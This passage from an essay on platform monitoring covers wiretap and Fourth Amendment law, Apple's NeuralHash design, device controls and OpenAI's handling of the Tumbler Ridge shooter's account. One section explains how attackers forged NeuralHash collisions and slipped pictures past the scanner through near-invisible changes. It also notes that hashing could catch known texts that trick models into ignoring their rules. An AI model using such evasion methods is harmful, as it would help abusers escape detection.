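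Some of these methods would work for hosted models. A provider can check who its large customers are and notice one person opening hundreds of accounts or sending thousands of nearly identical requests, all without reading a prompt. These checks would probably catch a lot of spam and bulk fraud, but they would miss the consultant, whose twenty questions in two weeks look like ordinary traffic. One person planning a break-in doesn't leave the pattern that robocallers do, because robocallers have to make many calls to earn money.

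### A carrier or a party to the conversation

A phone company carries a conversation between two people without taking part in it or needing to understand it. A chatbot provider's system writes the answers to the user's questions, so about half of the conversation comes from the provider.

A phone company can reasonably say that it isn't responsible for a fraudster's lies because it only transmitted them. A provider whose hosted model writes the lies can't make the same excuse, even though the fraudster asked for them. The provider chose how to train the model and which requests the model should refuse, so its claim to neutrality is much weaker.

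Wiretap law also protects users less from a party to the conversation than from an eavesdropper. Federal law generally lets someone record a conversation she is part of, unless she does it to commit a crime or civil wrong. In *Crowley v. CyberSource* (2001), a customer claimed that Amazon had intercepted the information he typed into its website. A federal court in California disagreed because he had sent the information to Amazon, which had simply received it. By that reasoning, a provider doesn't intercept prompts people send to its own chatbot.

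De Mello Barreto instead assumes that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act's limits on providers apply to AI companies. The two views would lead to different results mainly when a provider had neither consent nor a good reason to look. The separate rules on stored data fit chatbots better because they cover companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services". That helps Pfefferkorn's argument that police need a warrant for chat logs, since the argument then doesn't depend on treating a chatbot as a telephone line.

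European law has a similar gap. Since December 2020, the ePrivacy Directive's confidentiality rule has covered messaging apps as well as phone companies. But EU law defines a messaging service as one that lets people exchange information with other people. A chatbot on its own probably doesn't qualify, so its users rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation.

A provider may still have a duty to keep a conversation private even when it is a party to it. A doctor is a party to every consultation, and she still can't repeat what she hears. Her duty comes from her patients' need to speak freely, and people tell chatbots many of the same things. Doctors can break confidence in some emergencies, as providers can when someone's life is in danger. The provider's system may need to read a prompt, just as a rented laptop has to process keystrokes, but that doesn't justify sharing it around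 the company.

Courts have already had to decide who the parties are when a business uses another company's AI to talk to its customers. California's 1967 wiretap law bans outsiders from reading or listening to a communication in transit without everyone's consent. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), callers to companies including Verizon and Hulu complained that Google's customer-service AI had listened to and transcribed their calls. Google argued that it was only a tool the companies used, like a tape recorder. The judge let the case go ahead because Google had the capability to use the calls to improve its own AI models, whether or not it had done so.

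*Taylor v. ConverseNow* (2025) went further. A woman called Domino's to order a pizza, and a virtual assistant made by ConverseNow took the order. Although she spoke only to the AI, the judge refused to dismiss her claim that ConverseNow had eavesdropped on a conversation between her and Domino's. Both were early rulings on whether a case could continue. Other California judges have asked whether the outside company actually used the data for itself, which is harder for a customer to prove.

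These rulings matter less to someone who opens a chatbot's own app, because she knows which company she is writing to. But suppose the consultant types her questions into a help window on a software vendor's website, and the vendor sends them to a model that another company hosts. She may think she is talking only to the vendor. Under the *Ambriz* test, the model's host could count as an eavesdropper if it can use her words for its own purposes. Both cases concerned companies improving their products, so they leave open whether keeping her prompts to look for misuse counts as such a purpose.

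## Cloud providers and their customers' files

A file in cloud storage stays on the provider's machines until somebody deletes it, whereas most phone calls leave no recording. The provider can usually open the file at any time. Microsoft built one of the most widely used programs for finding child sexual abuse images among customers' photos, and runs it on its own consumer services. But in 2025, when journalists reported that an Israeli military unit was storing intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's servers, the company investigated without opening the unit's files.

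### How software recognises a known image

Microsoft's PhotoDNA program converts a picture to greyscale, lays a grid over it and gives each small square a number. Together the numbers form a "hash", a kind of fingerprint of the picture. Software then compares the hash with a list of hashes of known abuse images. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of child abuse material, supplies the list. Nobody can turn a hash back into a picture, and Microsoft adds that PhotoDNA can't identify a person or an object.

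Microsoft's *How we use Technology to detect harmful content* explains that the company also uses MD5, an older kind of hash. Changing a single pixel gives a picture a completely different MD5 hash, so MD5 finds only exact copies. A PhotoDNA hash changes only slightly when someone resizes or recolours a picture, and the software accepts a close match. Accepting close matches creates a small chance of a "collision", in which two different pictures match. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* studies both the algorithm's tolerance of changes and its risk of collisions. For videos, PhotoDNA hashes individual frames.

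PhotoDNA has to process every picture to calculate its hash, so Microsoft's claim that it "doesn't look at images or scan photos" goes too far. But all the program reveals about a family's holiday photos is that they don't match any on its list of known abuse images.

Finding old images still matters to the people in them. Microsoft's *How PhotoDNA for Video is being used to fight online child exploitation* (2018) cites a Canadian survey in which survivors described how the sharing of these recordings deepened their shame and sense of powerlessness. But hash matching can't find a picture that nobody has reported, including one of a child whose abuse is still going on. To find new pictures, providers use classifiers, programs that learn from examples to estimate whether a picture shows abuse. Similar software looks for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online in order to abuse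 them.

Classifiers make more mistakes. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against message scanning, quotes figures that companies gave the European Commission. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, reported error rates of 20% in 2023 and 13% in 2024 for detecting new abuse images and grooming. If those rates are the share of flags that were wrong, about one flag in eight was mistaken in 2024. Microsoft reported too little data to calculate an error rate, so outsiders can't easily check how well its detection works.

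### A father's photographs

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before an online appointment, and his phone automatically copied them to Google's cloud. Two days later Google closed his account. The father, identified only as Mark in Kashmir Hill's 2022 report in The New York Times, lost his email, contacts and family photos. He also lost his phone number, because he used Google's mobile service.

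Hash matching would not have caught these pictures, because they were new. Google's classifier flagged them. They did show a naked child, but the classifier had no information that a nurse had asked for them. Human review didn't fix the mistake. Google told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs. It also pointed to a video it had found in his account, of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman.

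Mark explained the medical reason in an appeal, but Google refused to restore the account. The San Francisco police obtained a warrant for its contents, and an investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator had trouble telling him because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark appealed again with the investigator's finding, and Google still refused. The appeals were of little use to him because Google gave so little weight to the evidence that cleared him.

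### A duty to report but not to search

The main American rule is 18 U.S.C. 2258A, *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022). A provider that gains "actual knowledge" of child sexual abuse material on its service must report it as soon as reasonably possible to NCMEC, which passes reports on to the police. A provider may also report signs that someone is planning such a crime, but it doesn't have to.

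According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, a large service that knowingly fails to make a required report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first offence and $1 million for a repeat. Once it reports, it must preserve the material for a year. But the statute does not require a provider to monitor its customers or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for anything.

A company can therefore avoid the duty by not looking. De Mello Barreto warns that a law requiring only reports may thus discourage monitoring. Meta, for example, reports abuse images from public Facebook feeds, but it can't see the pictures people send over WhatsApp, where encryption is the default.

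Congress had a constitutional reason to leave searching voluntary, because the Fourth Amendment can apply to a company that searches on the government's behalf. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules, including tests the rules encouraged but did not require.

If Congress ordered Google to scan every customer's photos to catch more abusers, courts might well treat Google as an agent of the state. Each scan would then be a government search of a person nobody suspected. Defendants would ask judges to exclude whatever the scans found, which could make abusers harder to convict.

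Carsten Rosenow tried this argument against the existing system. Yahoo and Facebook had searched his accounts and reported evidence that he was arranging to abuse children in the Philippines. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the Ninth Circuit rejected his claim that the companies were government agents. The court wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching" (quoted in de Mello Barreto), and the companies were free not to search.

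### How far the police may look

Under the private search doctrine, police may repeat a private party's search without a warrant, but they may not go beyond it. The leading case is *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). Federal Express employees opened a damaged package, found bags of white powder and called in federal drug agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents could look inside again because they would learn nothing that the employees hadn't already seen.

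This is hard to apply to hash matches because often nobody at the company has opened the customer's file. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had matched one of four pictures attached to an email. AOL sent the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four. The Tenth Circuit, in an opinion by then-Judge Neil Gorsuch, held that NCMEC was a government body or agent. Its analyst had gone further than AOL, which hadn't opened the email and had no match for the other three pictures. The courts later let the prosecution use the evidence because investigators had acted in good faith.

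In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), all four of the defendant's attachments matched pictures Google employees had already seen. Google reported them without anyone viewing his copies, and an investigator then opened them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit ruled that opening them went beyond Google's search, because the investigator learned what the pictures showed, whereas Google had reported only a match and a general category. The Second Circuit agreed in *United States v. Maher* (2024), though it let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had relied on the law in good faith. The Second Circuit also held that Google's terms of service, which warned that the company might review content, didn't remove the user's expectation of privacy against the government.

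Two other appeals courts, the Fifth and Sixth Circuits, had allowed police to open matched files without a warrant. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that a hash match made it virtually certain what the file would show. That may be true of a good match, but an officer who has one should then have no trouble persuading a judge to issue a warrant, and the judge can check that the officer opens only what the match concerns.

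### Europe's temporary exemption

In the United States, scanning survives constitutional challenges largely because it is voluntary. In Europe, a messaging or webmail service that scans voluntarily still needs an exemption from the ePrivacy Directive's confidentiality rules. The 2021 exemption expired on 3 April 2026, after the EU's institutions failed to agree on an extension. According to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026), EU governments approved a replacement on 23 July that runs until 3 April 2028. The General Data Protection Regulation governs private files in cloud storage instead, because storing a photo isn't a communication between people.

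The replacement, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), lets a provider report a match to a known image automatically but requires a person to confirm a suspected new image or suspected grooming before the provider reports it. Software may scan text only for patterns that suggest abuse, and it must not be able to deduce what the conversation is about.

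Providers must tell users about the scanning and delete the data within 12 months of detecting suspected abuse. If they block a user's account, they must tell the user how to complain to the company, a regulator or a court. The regulation doesn't cover audio or end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

Negotiators are still arguing about permanent rules. The anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that at least nine governments want to let providers look for known images, new images and grooming. The European Parliament wants searches to be approved in advance, target specific users and cover only known images.

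Reuter (2026) adds in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, has proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association fears this could lead to scanning on people's own devices. Its president, Stefan von Raumer, argues that mass surveillance without suspicion doesn't become lawful just because providers choose to do it. The next round of talks is due on 8 December 2026.

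The evidence for scanning is weaker than it should be after five years. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo scan voluntarily. Breyer cites 708,894 reports in 2024 but points out that the Commission couldn't say how many convictions resulted. Some reports may have led police to a child in danger without producing a conviction, but without conviction figures it is hard to show that scanning everyone's messages is proportionate.

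### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store vast numbers of phone calls intercepted from Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft, whose standard terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, opened a review.

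On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. He wrote that Microsoft had never accessed the ministry's content and that it does not do so "in this type of investigation". Its reviewers had instead examined the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

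These records supported parts of the Guardian's story. They contained evidence that the ministry was using AI services and storing data on Azure in the Netherlands, where the newspaper's sources had said the recordings were kept. Such records can show where a customer keeps its data and what it pays for, but not whose voices are on a recording or what officers did with it. A storage bill looks much the same whether the files are intercepted calls or ordinary backups. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

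Microsoft had detailed reporting from people with inside knowledge, and its own records were consistent with that reporting. This was probably enough evidence for a decision to stop selling a service, though it would have been weak evidence for accusing a particular officer of a crime.

Cutting off the service also had limited effects. According to a Guardian extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appeared to move the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first story. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft could stop storing the recordings on its own servers but couldn't make anyone delete them. In October, Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups published a letter urging Microsoft to suspend any other business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli military and government.

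### From files to prompts

Known abuse images are unusually easy to monitor for because possessing one is a crime in almost any circumstances. A provider that finds a match needs to know little about the customer. A phone call recording is harder to judge, since it could come from mass surveillance or from a company's customer-service archive. Prompts are usually ambiguous in the same way, as the security consultant's questions about software flaws show.

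Hash matching still has some use for AI. A provider can run it on pictures that people upload to a chatbot, and could use it to find copies of well-known texts that trick models into ignoring their rules. But the consultant writes her own questions, so they wouldn't be on any list. A provider that wants to detect a planned break-in has to use a classifier, and greater accuracy won't solve the problem that Mark ran into, because a classifier could correctly identify the consultant's question as one about crashing a server without having any information about her client's contract.

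Scale makes this worse. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 10,000, a service that handled a billion prompts a day would produce about 100,000 false alarms daily. The European rules for new images are therefore a better guide than the rules for known ones. A person should confirm a suspicion before the provider reports anyone, and the user should be able to contest any action taken against her account. The ban on software that can deduce the substance of a text would be much harder to apply to technical questions.

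However, human review can weaken the user's legal protection. If an employee reads the consultant's prompts and the provider reports them, police could argue under the private search doctrine that they may read the same prompts without a warrant. If only software has flagged the prompts, *Wilson* and *Maher* support requiring one. Even the Sixth Circuit's reasoning would be hard to apply, because nobody has seen her prompts before. Review is probably still worthwhile, because without it a provider would report many more innocent people.

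The kind of customer also matters, mostly because contracts differ. Microsoft checks photos and videos that people share through its consumer services, where users accept standard terms. Large organisations can negotiate confidentiality and often hold other people's secrets, so providers have good reason not to browse their files. But these organisations aren't necessarily less dangerous than individual users. An intelligence unit can harm far more people than a father with a phone, yet in these two cases the unit had much more privacy from its provider.

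An AI provider can make a business customer the same promise Microsoft made, and then rely on billing records and outside complaints. These sources might reveal a customer that suddenly buys a huge amount of computing power, but not the consultant's twenty questions. Microsoft found out about Unit 8200's recordings because people who knew about them talked to journalists, whereas someone planning a break-in alone has no colleagues who might do the same.

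## Checks built into devices people own

Cloud companies check customers' files on the companies' own machines. In August 2021 Apple announced that it would move part of this work onto the customer's iPhone. The phone would compare photos with a list of known child sexual abuse images before uploading them to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage. This is called on-device or client-side scanning. Apple never launched the system, but it published the design in unusual detail. The dispute over the plan is a good guide to what a company may build into a device it has already sold.

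### How Apple's check would have worked

Apple (2021) described a process that began on the phone and finished on the company's servers.

NeuralHash is Apple's counterpart to Microsoft's PhotoDNA. Both produce perceptual hashes and can find only copies of pictures already on a list.

Apple would include a hash on the list only if at least two child safety organisations, working under different governments, had each supplied it. That would make it harder for a single government to slip in pictures of, say, a protest. Apple then encrypted, or "blinded", the hashes so that the phone couldn't read them, and shipped the list inside the operating system. The phone could compare pictures against the list but couldn't learn the result.

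The phone would make a "safety voucher" for each photo uploaded to iCloud, an encrypted package containing the result of the comparison and a low-resolution copy of the photo. Apple would receive a voucher with every upload, whether or not the photo matched.

The servers could open the matching vouchers only after an account passed a threshold, which Apple expected to set at 30 matches. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains the cryptography behind this system for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Private set intersection lets two parties find the items that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. Apple's version also hides the shared items until there are enough of them, because each matching voucher in effect contributes one piece of the key needed to open them. Phones would also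 send some dummy vouchers so that Apple couldn't count the matches on an account below the threshold.

Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers would run a second, different hash on the low-resolution copies. If that hash also matched, an Apple employee would look at the copies and, if they showed abuse, close the account and report it to NCMEC. The servers would never open vouchers for photos that matched nothing, and a customer who switched off iCloud Photos would avoid the check.

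Apple's on-device check was designed to reveal less than scanning by Google and Microsoft, whose software processes every picture in readable form. The gain was smaller in practice because Apple held the keys to its customers' iCloud photos at the time and could have looked at them anyway.

### What the threshold does

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million ordinary photos and found three false matches, then found none in about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults. To be safe, it assumed a higher error rate of one in a million. Apple called this margin "two orders of magnitude", although one in a million is only about 33 times higher than three in 100 million.

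Suppose a customer has 100,000 photos, all of them legal. At one error per million, the average number of false matches in such a library, written λ, is 0.1. If each error is independent of the others, the chance of at least *t* false matches is approximately

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(t−1)/(t−1)!)

| Matches needed before Apple can look | Chance that this innocent account reaches the number |
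|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 in 10 |
| 2 | About 1 in 210 |
| 3 | About 1 in 6,500 |
| 5 | About 1 in 13 million |
| 8 | About 1 in 4 trillion |
| 30 | Less than 1 in 10^62 |

Among ten million such customers, a system that acted on a single match would wrongly flag about 950,000. A threshold of eight matches would meet Apple's target of fewer than one wrongly flagged account in a trillion. Apple chose 30 to protect customers with far more photos, and it assumed that every library was larger than the largest one it stored. By the same formula, a threshold of 30 meets the target for libraries of up to about 5.7 million photos.

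The drawback is that someone with 20 known abuse images would go unreported. Apple accepted this and described its goal as finding "collections" of such images.

The calculation holds only if errors are independent. Open Privacy, a Canadian research organisation, objected that outsiders knew nothing about Apple's test photos, and that NeuralHash might not treat all kinds of picture alike. Parents often take 40 nearly identical photos of a baby in the bath. If one of them matched by accident, several others might too, because NeuralHash gives similar pictures similar hashes. Those errors would not be independent, so the true risk could be much higher than one in a trillion. The second hash and the human reviewer would then have to catch the mistake.

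### Deliberate collisions

The formula also doesn't account for people who try to cause a match. A version of NeuralHash was already in iPhones, and outsiders worked out how it operated in barely two weeks. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous programmers had made harmless pictures with the same hashes as other pictures and released a toolkit for making more. The basic method is to change a picture's pixels slightly, over and over, moving its hash closer to the target each time. Different pictures were also found to share hashes by accident, including two pairs among the 14 million in ImageNet, a public research collection.

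*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) warned that an attacker could use doctored pictures to get an innocent person reported or to flood Apple with false alarms. Apple answered that these pictures would probably fail the second hash, and that a reviewer would see they weren't abuse.

This is a fairly good answer to the fear that someone could be framed. An attacker would need hashes of real abuse images, which the blinded list doesn't reveal. He would also need about 30 doctored pictures that produced matches on both hashes, got into the victim's iCloud library and still looked like abuse to a person.

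Apple had a weaker answer to people who want to avoid detection. Abelson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 99.9% of pictures escaped the scanner after researchers made almost invisible changes to them. An abuser with a copy of NeuralHash can check that such a change alters the hash before he uploads anything, whereas he would have to guess if the scanner ran only on a company's server.

### "Bugs in Our Pockets"

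Abelson and colleagues are fourteen computer security researchers, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two founders of modern cryptography. Their main objection would apply even if NeuralHash made no errors.

A scanner on a phone could examine notes, drafts and photos that the owner never meant to share, whereas a scanner on a server can examine only what customers send to it. Apple limited its check to photos bound for iCloud, but that limit was a policy decision that an ordinary software update could reverse. Antivirus programs also search people's devices, but they do so to protect the owner, whereas Apple's scanner would search for evidence against her.

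The researchers expected governments to ask for checks on more kinds of content. The European Union already wanted to detect terrorism and organised crime as well as child abuse. They also cited Green Dam, a program that China ordered to be installed on all new personal computers in 2009. The authorities advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them. It was so badly written that any website a user visited could take over the computer.

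Apple had tried to address this concern in advance. It planned to ship the same list to every iPhone in the world and publish a fingerprint of the list so that customers could check their copy. Auditors could confirm that nobody had added to the hashes that child safety organisations supplied. Apple's reviewers would report only child abuse, and the company promised to refuse any request to look for anything else.

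These safeguards would make it hard to add a picture secretly, but they would do much less against a government that acted openly. A country could pass a law requiring Apple to search for banned political material, and Apple would have to obey it or stop selling phones there. Abelson and colleagues think companies eventually comply with demands from countries where they have large sales or employees. A government could pass such a law even if Apple had never built a scanner, but Apple could then reply that no such tool existed. That reply is harder to make once the tool is on a billion phones.

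This kind of expansion has some precedent. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared list of hashes of terrorist propaganda, using much the same technique companies had first used for abuse images. The shared list may well have been a good idea, but it suggests that companies rarely limit a useful detector to one purpose.

### Apple's withdrawal

Apple postponed the plan within weeks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, had delivered a petition against it with more than 60,000 signatures. In December 2022 Apple dropped the plan for good. KSL NewsRadio's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos* quotes the company's statement that "children can be protected without companies combing through personal data". The same day, Apple announced an optional setting that encrypts most iCloud data, including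 photos, so that Apple can't read it.

Apple (2023) explained the decision more fully in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child safety campaign that wanted Apple to revive the plan. Erik Neuenschwander, the company's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning everyone's iCloud photos would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit. He also asked how users could know that nobody had reconfigured the tool to look for political activity or religious persecution. Critics had asked Apple the same question two years earlier, and Neuenschwander didn't say which of Apple's safeguards had proved inadequate.

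He added that scanning elsewhere had harmed innocent people who shared ordinary pictures of their babies. That is a good argument against classifiers, like the one that flagged the San Francisco father's medical photographs to Google, but it is weak against Apple's own plan, which searched only for known images and very probably would not have flagged his.

Apple did keep a feature called Communication Safety, which it had announced at the same time. Software on a child's phone recognises nudity in messages and warns the child before they view or send the picture. Apple learns nothing about the picture or the warning. The original version would also have alerted the parents of a child under 13 who ignored the warnings. Abelson and colleagues worried that these alerts could reveal to parents that a child was gay before the child was ready to tell them. Apple left the alerts out when it released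 the feature in December 2021. The warnings attracted far less opposition than the alerts, although both depended on software examining a child's pictures.

### Lawsuits over the missing scanner

Two people using the names "Amy" and "Jessica" sued Apple on behalf of victims whose abuse images circulate on iCloud. They argued that iCloud was defective because Apple could have detected known images and chose not to. Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case in July 2026 based on Section 230, the federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs can't refile it. BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that they were considering their options.

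Wise was unhappy with the result. She wrote that the children in the pictures "deserve better", and that if lawmakers want companies to look for such images, they must require it. In *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*, the law professor Eric Goldman objects that she mentioned encryption only twice. He argues that forcing Apple to scan private files would create a weakness that criminals and governments could exploit.

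A law like the one Wise suggested would also raise the Fourth Amendment problem with compulsory searches. That problem may come up sooner in West Virginia, which sued Apple in February 2026 under its consumer protection law and wants a court to order the company to detect abuse images. According to the West Virginia Attorney General, Apple made 267 reports to NCMEC in 2023, while Google made 1.47 million and Meta more than 30.6 million. The gap exists mainly because Apple doesn't search iCloud Photos, a choice the law allows. But Meta's total also comes from huge social networks where people share pictures with strangers, so the numbers don't show how much abuse material iCloud holds.

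*Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court* (Douglas, 2026) reports that the case will stay in West Virginia state court. Other states may follow West Virginia. *Kobach Confronts Apple* (Kansas Attorney General, 2026) announced a letter in March that threatened enforcement unless Apple protects iCloud against this material.

The European Commission proposed in 2022 that authorities should be able to order companies to scan, even on encrypted services. On those services, that would in practice mean scanning on the user's device. EU governments dropped compulsory scanning from their negotiating position in November 2025, and the current argument is mostly about what companies may do voluntarily. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 allows the regulator, Ofcom, to require companies to use approved detection technology. When Parliament passed the act, ministers said Ofcom wouldn't use this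 power on encrypted messages until it was technically feasible.

### Printers

Apple's plan was unusual mainly because people heard about it beforehand. Colour laser printers had been working against some of their owners for years.

Many color laser printers print a pattern of tiny, almost invisible yellow dots on every page. In 2005 researchers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation decoded the pattern from one Xerox model, a grid of 15 columns and eight rows that recorded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. Manufacturers had added such codes to help governments trace counterfeit money, and most buyers didn't know about them. Owners normally can't turn the dots off, but in 2018 researchers in Dresden released software that hides the code by adding more dots.

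The dots send no information to anyone, so an investigator needs the page itself and a record that connects the printer with a buyer. But the printer marks every page, so a code intended to trace forged banknotes also identifies the source of a political leaflet or a leaked document. In 2017 The Intercept published a secret National Security Agency report, and the scanned pages still had their dots. The FBI's public account of how it found the source, Reality Winner, relied on other evidence. Records showed that only six people had printed the report, and that Winner, one of the six, had emailed The Intercept from her work computer. The dots could still have helped confirm that she was the source.

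Some copiers and image-editing programs also won't copy banknotes. They can detect the notes by features such as a pattern of small rings that central banks print on them. Adobe added banknote detection to Photoshop at the request of central banks, and customers discovered it when the program wouldn't open their pictures of banknotes. Owners usually can't remove the check, though they can use other software.

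Apart from its secrecy, banknote detection is about as harmless as a built-in control can be. Abelson and colleagues cite it as a control with a properly limited purpose. Central banks design the notes, so they can add a pattern that is easy to recognise. Few people have a good reason to copy a banknote exactly, and those who do can ask the central bank. If the software makes a mistake, the owner finds out immediately and nobody else does.

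### Drones

DJI, the Chinese company that makes most consumer drones, began building flight limits into its products in 2013. A drone would check its position against a map and would not take off in places such as near major airports. Pilots could ask DJI to unlock many of these zones, and sometimes had to even when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had already approved the flight.

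No US law required the limits, and a voluntary limit protects the public only as long as the company keeps it. In January 2025 DJI removed the limits in the United States and replaced them with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. It said the operator, not the manufacturer, should have final responsibility. Some safety experts criticised the announcement, which came days after a drone had hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles.

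The FAA requires most drones to broadcast an identification signal while they fly, under a rule called remote identification. It has fully enforced the rule since March 2024. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone app can receive the drone's identification number, position and speed, along with the position of the pilot or take-off point. The FAA can connect the number to a registered owner and share the name with police. Drones under 250 grams are exempt if people fly them only for fun.

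The agency first proposed that drones also send this information over the internet to private companies, but it dropped that requirement after objections. A drone with a built-in transmitter must be unable to take off if the transmitter isn't working, and the owner may not disable it.

A drone user argued that the federal rule requiring most drones to broadcast their location amounted to a constant search without a warrant. In *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), a federal appeals court disagreed, because people generally fly drones in the open, where others can see them. The court left room for pilots to challenge particular uses of the data. Its reasoning wouldn't extend to a scanner that reads private notes on a phone, because those notes aren't in public view.

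### Gun parts and 3D printers

In March 2025 Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, asked the Chinese manufacturer Creality to install software that stops its 3D printers from making gun parts. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed requiring such software by law, and legislators in Washington State and California introduced bills to require it too. Washington's bill called for a block that even a user with significant technical skill couldn't defeat. As introduced, California's bill would create a state list of approved printers, ban sales of others from 2029 and make it a crime to disable the software. Legislatures often amend such bills heavily before voting on them.

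Supporters of making 3D printers block gun parts have a serious purpose, since untraceable guns kill people and a printer can make one in a private home. But gun parts are much harder to recognise than banknotes, because they don't carry the pattern of rings that central banks print on money. Many parts look like ordinary tubes, brackets or handles, and a designer can split one into pieces or change its outline. A detector strict enough to catch slightly altered guns would also stop people from making plumbing parts and toys.

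Checks are also easier to remove from 3D printers than from copiers. Many 3D printers run open-source software, which owners can replace, and some people build the whole machine from standard components. A law could make unrestricted printers hard to buy in shops, but it would affect determined gunmakers much less than other people.

### Blocking, marking and reporting

| Control | What it does | Who wanted it | Did owners know? | Can they remove it? |
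|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's photo check | Would have reported owners after about 30 matches and human review | Apple | Yes, before launch | Yes, by turning off iCloud Photos |
| Printer dots | Mark every page | Governments fighting counterfeiting | Mostly not | No, but software can obscure them |
| Banknote detection | Blocks copying | Central banks | Often not | Usually not |
| DJI's US flight limits | Blocked some flights until 2025 | DJI | Yes | Many zones, with DJI's approval |
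| Remote identification | Broadcasts the drone's and pilot's location | The FAA | Yes, through a public rule | Not legally, if the drone needs it |
| 3D-printer bills | Would block gun parts | State politicians and prosecutors | Yes, through public bills | The bills aim to prevent it |

It seems reasonable to object least to a device that blocks one narrow act, more to one that marks its output, and most to one that reports its owner. The main reason is that owners can notice and get around a mistaken block more easily than a mistaken report. A photographer whose software won't open a harmless picture knows about it and can use another program, but a person whose phone wrongly reports her may learn of it only when she loses her account or the police arrive.

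The categories aren't fully separate, though. A device has to recognise something before it can block it, and if the device has an internet connection, a software update could make it report what it recognises. A copier with no connection can't send such a report. A 3D printer that sends each design to the manufacturer for checking is already close to reporting, even if the law requires only blocking.

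Some identifying marks can also reveal information in real time. Printer dots are useless until somebody obtains the page, but a drone's remote identification signal lets strangers locate its pilot during the flight. Watermarks in AI-generated pictures and proposed location checks in AI chips should likewise be examined for who can read the information and when.

A block can also be too broad. It might keep a rescue team's drone on the ground or stop an engineer from printing a harmless bracket. The distinction between blocking and reporting is a useful starting point, but a narrow report could sometimes be easier to justify than a broad block. Apple's plan would have reported far fewer innocent people than a poor gun detector would obstruct.

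Narrowness is the hardest condition to meet for text. Abelson and colleagues describe how Europol, the EU's police agency, searched messages using a list of about 5,000 words, including slang for drugs and guns. They expect that such a list on everyone's phones would flag many hunters, gun collectors and writers. A similar list for hacking would probably flag the security consultant's questions about mail servers. To do better, software on her laptop would have to examine everything she typed and guess her intentions.

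## Consumer chatbots and reports to the police

Companies that run consumer chatbots already use software to guess what users intend, but they do so on their own servers, which receive every prompt anyway. If the software flags someone who seems likely to hurt others, an employee may have to decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI's staff had to make that decision about a ChatGPT user in June 2025 and chose not to tell the police.

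### Tumbler Ridge

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February 2026. According to the letter, an automated system detected the user's account, and human reviewers then considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They banned the account but didn't refer her, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, which was the threshold for referral at the time. The conversations involved gun violence, according to The Verge's *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI* (2026).

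On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then went to a secondary school, where she killed five children and a teacher before killing herself. Police said about 25 other people were hurt, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

After her name became public, OpenAI discovered her second ChatGPT account and shared it with the police. O'Leary wrote that the company has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but it had missed her.

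The letter doesn't describe what was in either account. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that the shooter relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the attack. That seems to conflict with what the reviewers found, but the shooter may have done the planning on the other account, or the reviewers may have understood "planning" narrowly.

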